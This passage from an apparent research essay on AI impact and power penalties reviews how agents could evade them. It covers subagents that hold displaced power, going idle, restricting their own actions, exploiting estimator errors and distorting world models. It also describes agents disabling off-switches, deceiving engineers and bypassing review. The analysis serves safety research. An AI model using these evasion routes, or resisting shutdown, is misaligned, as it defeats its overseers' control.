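Causal feedback did better than the penalty mainly because agents did 31 more harmless favours with it, while the number of harmful favours was about as low with either. Every favour bypasses review, so whether the extra favours are an improvement depends on how much the company cares about review. The penalty was also only a scoring rule in a prompt, so the results don't show what training on it would do. And it was far more specific than a general power measure, since it applied only when another team's test failed, whereas AUP could also penalize the careful change for making new things possible.

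Choudhury and colleagues found an unusually direct hint that restricting requests for help can shift favours to another route. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, direct requests to the owner stopped. Owners still did favours in 61 percent of tasks, down from 86 percent, by picking up requests they saw in the shared channel. These volunteered favours rose from about 103 to 122 in 200 tasks, and the share that did harm stayed at 44 percent. A stricter rule to make only the changes their own task needed ended the favours, but the requesting agents then completed none of their tasks.

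The best result came from a smaller test in which the reviewer always responded. Favours disappeared, and the requesting agents succeeded in 93 percent of tasks, compared with 54 percent when the reviewer stopped responding. A company that wants to penalize surplus access should therefore first make sure that its agents can get the access they need by asking.

### Whether a measure can do without values

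Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the trouble with λ is part of a more general problem. In a discussion under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post by Turner (as TurnTrout), Shah doubted that any impact measure could be value-free (independent of what people want), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (leaving the agent able to do things worth doing) all at once. For example, if no task is worth more than 1 point, a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action other than the no-op is value-free and safe, but it isn't useful because the agent never acts.

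One of Shah's examples shows why the conflict might be unavoidable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, did no great harm. But if people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, it would have been a catastrophe. A value-free measure gives AlphaGo the same penalty in both cases, so it must either block a harmless program in our world or allow a catastrophe in the other. Similarly, obtaining an administrator key can be the purpose of one of the coding agent's jobs and an abuse in another.

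Turner replied that people have often mistaken "I don't presently see how to do it" for a proof that something can't be done. One person had worked on AUP for two months at that point, and it had already solved several problems that had looked hopeless. Shah agreed that the claim was unproven, but wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to their measure.

Turner also suggested that AUP could respond to people's values without learning them. People who dislike what an agent is doing may switch it off, which would greatly change what it can attain, so an agent that foresees this is penalized for plans people would object to. Shah thought this might cover a good part of the problem, but noted that it depends on people being able to react. The approach also wouldn't help when people want the agent to do something drastic, such as stopping an asteroid. And the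 measure becomes less value-free as it relies more on approval. Turner later accepted that Shah's three criteria were about right.

Krakovna, who largely agreed with Shah, told AXRP that making a measure value-free was not that important, but was unsure whether building preferences into one would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general. One possible advantage is that a separate low-impact term would make the reward function easier to inspect. Some of the information about preferences may also be easy to get. Turner and colleagues note that Shah and others had developed a method that infers preferences from the agent's starting state. For instance, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful not to break it.

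Shah's argument seems right about strictly value-free measures, and the three plans are a small example of it. When the wanted and unwanted repairs score nearly the same on the measure, adjusting λ can't separate them. But a designer can fix that case without a full account of human values. It is enough to know that this repair doesn't require permanent administrator rights, which an engineer can check.

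### Raising the user's power instead

A different approach is to reward an agent for increasing its user's power, so that help counts in its favour. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to assistants that suggest code while a person types. These assistants often write too much, and when they guess wrongly what the programmer wants, the programmer has to find and undo the mistake. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

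The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word). It then keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold set by the designer, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. With η = 0.32, the combined probability has to stay above 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, and the last one determines which list a loop will process. The running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.36, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the choice of list to the programmer.

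The link to empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token is at most its entropy:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token).

If a token is predictable, its entropy is low, so the programmer loses little influence when the assistant types it. But a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The method treats the name as a decision for the programmer anyway because, like empowerment itself, it counts choices whether or not they matter.

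Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with a large language model simulating the programmer. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the best result from the other assistants in brackets. The other assistants were untrained models, some with a cap on suggestion length, and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

| Assistant | Programmer: Gemma-3-27B | Programmer: Llama-3.3-70B |
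|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% (7.0%) | 28.2% (17.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% (10.1%) | 21.8% (19.8%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% (10.1%) | 24.9% (17.4%) |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, though the gap for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The results compare assistants with one another and not with a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much the assistant helped.

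In the human study, 18 people worked on a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and each was roughly half as long. The study had no other trained assistant, so participants may have preferred Empower partly because its suggestions were fewer and shorter.

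The human study also used a much looser threshold. With η = 4, a continuation needs a total probability of only about 0.06, so the assistant in the earlier example would learn to choose the list as well. People still preferred the assistant, so it is less clear that they liked it because it left decisions to them.

Neither experiment tested whether the method limits the assistant's own power. The assistant could only propose text, which the programmer was free to reject, and it had no passwords, tools or colleagues. Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether people gained control over anything beyond the program on their screen, and fifteen minutes is too short to show whether people come to depend on the assistant. The tasks also involved no one else, so they could not show the harm to bystanders seen in gridworlds when assistants maximized one user's empowerment.

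Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that take an action themselves when the user would predictably have taken it. This could be dangerous for a coding agent with access to company systems. According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic found that users accept about 93 percent of the permission requests its coding agent shows them. That rate is above a threshold of 0.8, so the agent would learn to approve its own requests unless the model can tell risky requests from routine ones.

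## Loopholes that the measures create

Even with a workable λ, an agent can lower the measurement without lowering its influence. Training rewards any plan that does the job and keeps the measurement low, even if the agent has found power that the formula doesn't count. The company's credential count had this weakness, which is why displacement looked likely. General measures don't depend on a list, but they rely on assumptions about who acts and what the agent could do next, and a capable agent can exploit those assumptions.

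### Power held by a subagent

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can therefore escape the penalty by building a second agent to hold the power.

Suppose administrator rights would help with all three of the coding agent's auxiliary goals. The table gives the Q-values after four possible actions, and the last column gives the AUP penalty before scaling.

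| Action | Test server | Database | Documentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Take administrator rights | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Start a job that has the rights and obeys the agent | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Start a job that has the rights and acts for itself | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The obedient job doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty. The agent could order it to migrate the database, so the job's abilities count towards the agent's own values.

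The independent job escapes the penalty because a Q-value measures what the agent would attain if it switched to an auxiliary goal at the next step. The 8 for the database, for example, is what the agent would attain if it then worked only on the migration. If the agent made such a switch, Armstrong's subagent would help or hinder it just enough to keep the value unchanged. The subagent is otherwise unrestricted, and since the agent never turns to an auxiliary goal, the restraint never takes effect.

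Once the subagent is running, the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. AUP compares each action with a no-op, so the penalty for a no-op is zero whatever the subagent does.

To use this loophole, the agent has to give up control of the subagent and trust it, though the two may share a goal. In Armstrong's most extreme version, the first agent is sealed inside the second, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The second agent is then just the first one with fewer restrictions. *Appendix*, a companion post by Armstrong, uses a similar promise to control the first agent's values, which works because an order that the agent could give counts towards them even if it never gives it.

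The agent also has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent. Armstrong shows how it could do this in small worlds but doesn't prove that it always can, and a long list of auxiliary goals makes it harder because the agent has to hold more values steady. But the penalty doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the penalty for doing the work directly. A coding agent can start a job with a single command, so the building stage offers little protection.

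### Baselines, gains and losses

The inaction baseline is harder to escape, because going idle doesn't reset the comparison. Armstrong tests it in a gridworld where a robot earns 1 point the first time any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is eight moves away at the start and so has a value of γ⁸. Nothing changes unless the robot acts, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state, with a value of γ⁸.

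If the penalty applies only to gains and λ is high, the robot has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, so its route to the blue button takes 28 moves. A subagent can take a short corridor past the red button and arrive in nine. At γ = 0.95, the point is worth 0.63 after nine moves and 0.24 after 28, so the subagent is worth building if building it takes fewer than 19 moves. The subagent comes within one move of the red button, but the robot is still eight moves away and its value hasn't changed.

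The penalty still limits the subagent somewhat. If the subagent were about to step on the red button, the robot could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the robot's value would rise and the penalty would apply. The measure therefore penalizes pressing the button rather than being able to press it. Armstrong compares this to an older proposal called twenty billion questions. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the designer picks a huge number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the agent for changing them. That may prevent some damage, but a power penalty is supposed to apply before the agent uses its power.

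Penalties on losses are harder to evade. In another version of the gridworld, the robot must give up its legs for the subagent to walk. Without legs, the robot can't reach the red button, so its value drops and the penalty applies. The robot can avoid the penalty by keeping command of the subagent, but then it has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP much more than relative reachability, which in its original form penalizes only losses. Naiff and Goel add that relative reachability still allows the agent to gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can do great harm while preserving its own options.

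AUP's absolute value penalizes both increases and decreases in the agent's values, so to avoid the penalty the agent needs a subagent that it controls just enough to keep those values from falling, but not enough to raise them. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries little cash but keeps a bank card.

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting, but it weakens even a penalty on losses, because that penalty also falls to zero once the agent goes idle. Inaction rollouts restore part of the protection. The agent does nothing after building the subagent, both in the rollout and in reality, so the subagent can't behave well in one case and badly in the other.

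Empowerment has a related gap because it counts what the agent's own actions can bring about, so a subagent that ignores its maker adds nothing. But the subagent in the AUP argument responds to its maker. If it stands aside whenever the agent changes course, the agent's choice determines whether it acts, which can add as much as 1 bit of empowerment. An agent under both penalties would need a subagent that evades both, which should be harder to design. Human-side measures don't refer to the agent's abilities, so they avoid the problem as long as the model predicts what the subagent will do.

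A tester watching the coding agent under AUP would see its penalties drop almost to zero and the agent become inactive, while merges and permission changes continued under another account. The power would have been displaced to a holder that the penalty doesn't count, just as the company's three counters missed the scheduled job. Naiff and Goel point out that this holder could also be a person whom the agent persuades to act for it. An engineer, for example, already has the credentials to make these changes.

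### Making the task the auxiliary goal

Three days after Armstrong's post, Turner proposed using the task reward R as the only auxiliary goal, because agents usually gain power in order to do better at their own goal. In Armstrong's gridworld, the blue button would then also play the red button's role. If a subagent were on its way to the blue button, the robot could attain more reward because it would only have to wait, so the penalty would apply.

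The proposal rests on an inequality:

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s).

V_R(s) is the most task reward that the agent can collect from state s, and V_AUP(s) is the most it can collect after subtracting penalties. Penalties can only lower a policy's score, so V_AUP(s) cannot exceed V_R(s). If a subagent held V_R down to 10 points to avoid a penalty, the agent could not score more than 10 from there. This limit does not hold for random auxiliary goals, because their values can stay at 10, 8 and 12 while the agent's ability to do its own task rises a hundredfold.

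Turner made three further changes. Earning reward is not the same as gaining power, so the new formula ignores the immediate reward and compares only what the agent can attain afterwards. It penalizes only gains, because modest plans often use up an opportunity. It also divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, since the old scale made the penalty shrink as the agent grew more powerful. The penalty becomes

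λ · max(0, E[V_R after the action] − E[V_R after a no-op]) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, no-op)).

Suppose the coding agent can accept administrator rights, finish a repair or do nothing. If it does nothing, the offer of rights lapses. Afterwards it could earn another 11 points if it accepted the rights, 9.9 if it finished the repair and 10 if it did nothing. The repair also earns 1 point immediately. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 10.45 for accepting, 10.405 for the repair and 9.5 for doing nothing, so the denominator is 10.45 − 9.5 = 0.95. The penalty for accepting the rights is λ × 1/0.95, or about 1.05λ, while the repair has no penalty.

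In the gridworld with the off-switch, Turner found that an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. Under the basic formula, the agent disabled it at any λ up to 1.

Krakovna objected that the change gives up the main advantage of AUP. Designers add an impact penalty because the task reward may be wrong, and random goals at least cover many outcomes that people care about. Krakovna's example was an agent that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at designing viruses, but not from letting a virus escape if a pandemic didn't improve that ability. A tester would see great damage with no rise in measured power. This is a new fault rather than displacement, because the agent hasn't swapped one form of influence for another.

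Shah doubted that an agent can optimize a goal without becoming better able to optimize it. Turner offered the analogy of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or spread propaganda that led others to hand over paperclips. Turner agreed these were good questions. Turner later agreed that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but still thought the underlying idea might have a better formulation.

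Armstrong replied by returning to the no-op, which the agent can still use to avoid all later penalties once a subagent exists. Building the subagent can also escape the penalty. Suppose that building it is close to the best thing the agent can do for its task. Armstrong imagines a subagent that would waste a turn if the agent finished building it on time, but not if the agent finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a step then have the same value, so comparing them shows no gain.

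The inequality still holds in this case, but it isn't enough because it limits the agent's score to V_R without limiting V_R itself, and V_R is already high when the agent can easily build a subagent. The penalty applies only to the difference from a no-op, and the prospect of building the subagent cancels out because it is also there after a no-op. For the same reason, AUP only lightly penalizes other influence that the agent can gain at any time.

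Turner largely accepted this diagnosis and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. Earlier objections to AUP had often concerned fixable design choices. This one remained after every other improvement, which Turner considered weak evidence that it was harder to fix. Armstrong hadn't shown that a capable agent can always build a subagent without a penalty, and Turner hadn't found a formula that prevents this and still permits useful work.

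Krakovna suggested a test that doesn't involve subagents. The agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good measure should lead the agent to choose the first option for some value of λ. If the agent switches directly from takeover to doing nothing as λ rises, the measure fails in the same way as the one that penalized the company's ordinary repair too heavily.

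### Removing the comparison with doing nothing

Armstrong's argument uses the no-op term twice, once while the agent builds the subagent and again when it goes idle. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered deleting the term, which would leave a penalty on the values themselves:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a).

An idle agent would then still be penalized for whatever it could attain. But the commenter also saw a serious drawback. The coding agent's value for migrating the database doesn't depend on who migrates it. If the engineers are about to migrate it, the agent only has to wait, and its value might rise from 8 to 11. In AUP, the engineers' work raises both terms, so the increase cancels out. Without the no-op term, the increase adds 3 points to the agent's penalty, which the agent can avoid by holding the engineers back.

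According to the commenter, the loophole exists because AUP doesn't distinguish people from subagents. With the no-op term, the agent isn't penalized for whatever others would do anyway, and those others include any subagent that is already running. Without the term, the agent is penalized for what its subagents do, but also for what its colleagues do. To treat the two differently, the measure would need some notion of responsibility, which the commenter thought had to draw on details of the environment. Another participant called responsibility a red herring and expected simple measures to be enough.

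Another suggestion was that the deletion might work well if the agent could observe only part of the world. Presumably, what people achieve out of its sight would then not change its values. That would give the agent an incentive not to look at what the engineers are doing, which is awkward for a program that has to work with them.

The interference test should expose this fault. With the task reward removed, an agent under ordinary AUP has no reason to do anything, while one under the altered penalty might start obstructing engineers. A resource penalty on the agent's own gains doesn't create this incentive. The fault is arguably worse than the loophole the altered penalty was meant to close, because the penalty now gives the agent a reason to disempower people.

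### Agents that restrict themselves

A subagent is only one way to exploit a measure of what the agent could do next. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can lower such a measure by restricting its own future actions. If the robot in the gridworld can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight down the short corridor. It passes close to the red button but can't turn towards it, so its value doesn't rise. The robot is weaker by this measure, but it reaches the blue button sooner than before.

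The coding agent might similarly hold administrator rights that stop working whenever it turns to the test server, the database or the documentation. Its auxiliary values would stay at 10, 8 and 12, but it could still lock the engineers out of the release path. Turner gave a comparable example of an agent that builds a machine to watch it and limit what it can do only if it starts to pursue the auxiliary goal.

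The restriction must be hard to undo. If the agent could lift it in one step, the Q-values would already include lifting it, and the measured power would hardly fall. Self-weakening is therefore not always bad, because a company often wants an agent to hold narrower rights. For example, a key that can only restart the test server is safer than one that opens every system. Self-weakening becomes a problem when it restricts the agent's ability to reach the goals in the measure but not its ability to take actions that could hurt someone.

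More auxiliary goals would make such a tailored restriction harder to find, but in SafeLife additional learned goals made the penalty less effective. A tester could instead keep some auxiliary goals out of training and calculate the agent's values for them afterwards. If those values rise while the values for the training goals stay flat, the agent has moved its power to abilities that the penalty doesn't cover, which is another form of displacement.

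A cruder way for an agent to reduce a penalty on its level of empowerment is to destroy things it could otherwise control. For example, it might break a vase so that it no longer has a choice about what to do with it. A tester would see the empowerment score fall because of the damage. A list of penalized resources doesn't reward destruction in this way, so the empowerment penalty creates a new loophole.

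### Training against an estimator's errors

All these loopholes would exist even if the designer could calculate the measure exactly. In practice, a coding agent trains against an estimate of it, and training favours actions whose penalties are underestimated.

Suppose the agent can finish a job in 100 ways, each of which should carry a penalty of 1 point. The estimator makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its estimates average 1 point, so a check on a random sample would find nothing wrong. But if the agent picks the way with the lowest estimate, it is penalized about 0.25 points on average. With 10,000 ways to choose from, the lowest estimate is below zero on average, which gives the agent a bonus. So the more options the agent searches, the more the estimator understates the penalty for the one it picks. If some options are much more dangerous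 than others, the agent may also end up with one of those.

Naiff and Goel propose training a model on people's ratings of how much impact various actions have. They warn that an agent might learn to manipulate this check and exploit its mistakes, and they call for research on how often this happens. They suggest teaching the concept of impact only after the agent has learned its model of the world, for example with a separate classifier, so that updates to the world model don't distort the concept.

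Naiff and Goel also describe a more direct danger. If the agent calculates its impact with its own world model, it has an incentive to change that model so that its actions appear to have little effect. They consider this incentive stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because reward tampering only produces a higher reward, while a distorted world model would also free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world.

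To detect either problem, a tester needs a second estimate that isn't used in training. If the penalty decreases when measured by the training estimator but not by the second one, the agent has learned to exploit the first estimator's errors. The two should use different data and methods, or they may share errors. Retraining the estimator on the agent's latest behaviour corrects the mistakes the agent has already found, but it may introduce others. EELMA's errors with invented tool calls would matter more in training than in an audit, because the agent could learn to produce whatever misleads the estimator.

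When the underestimated actions bring influence, this is also displacement, but the gaps are harder to find than those in a list. Anyone who reads the company's list can see that it leaves out persuasion, whereas a neural network's blind spots can't be found by reading the network.

One partial remedy is to optimize less strongly. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham let the agent choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(β·Q), where Q is the action's estimated value in bits of long-term human power. If one action appears 1 bit better than another, the agent is twice as likely to choose it with β = 1, and 32 times as likely with β = 5. A low β limits how much an overestimate of Q can raise an action's probability, but it also makes the agent choose worse actions more often.

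### Unwanted ways to increase human power

Heitzig and Potham's agent tries to increase people's power instead of limiting its own, which creates different incentives. Heitzig and Potham examine several, including some that concern the off-switch.

In their model, a person has y bits of power while the agent is running and x bits without it. The agent can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. When x and y are large, it prefers a working pause button to having both disabled roughly as long as

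p · γ · (y − x) < 1,

where p is the chance that the person pauses it at any step. If the agent's help is worth 10 bits, it tolerates a pause about once every ten steps. If its help is worth 20 bits, it tolerates one only about every 20 steps. The agent therefore has more reason to disable the button the more useful it is, and the more often people want to press it.

The agent might also deceive people about one another. Suppose two engineers could repair a shared module together, but each will start only if the other does, and each correctly expects the other not to bother. If the agent told each that the other had promised to help, they could make the repair and both could attain more. Heitzig and Potham expect such deception when accurate beliefs lead to a poor outcome for everyone. They suggest penalizing the agent for the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and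 what its model predicts. This would give the agent a reason to share its model, but the penalty would be only as accurate as that model.

Other effects are less deliberate. An agent that does research and shares its findings may gain more power than the people it helps if it alone understands some of the results. It may also take power from one person to give others more, or reduce people's power now to increase it later. The objective's parameters, such as the inequality aversion ξ, control how readily the agent makes these trades.

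Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. They gave the same answer in 2025. This is not a strong defence, because they are judging the agent's conduct by the measure in question. In the later paper, they concede that their metrics will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of power.

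Another proposal is for the agent to plan as if it might become corrupted and start to minimize people's power. This should give it a reason to keep the destroy button working, because people would need the button if that happened. The two-button model leaves out the possibility of corruption, so it doesn't show how likely corruption would have to be before the agent left the button alone.

The human-power score would rise in all these cases, so to find the faults a tester would have to press the buttons and ask the engineers separately what they expect of each other. These faults are new because the agent's objective directly rewards the unwanted behaviour, and the agent isn't avoiding a penalty on some other form of influence.

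In the two-button model, the ability to destroy the agent already counts towards the person's power, but the agent's help can outweigh the loss of that ability. For the off-switch, at least, the company has a simple alternative. It can make a working off-switch a fixed requirement, so that no amount of help can compensate for disabling it.
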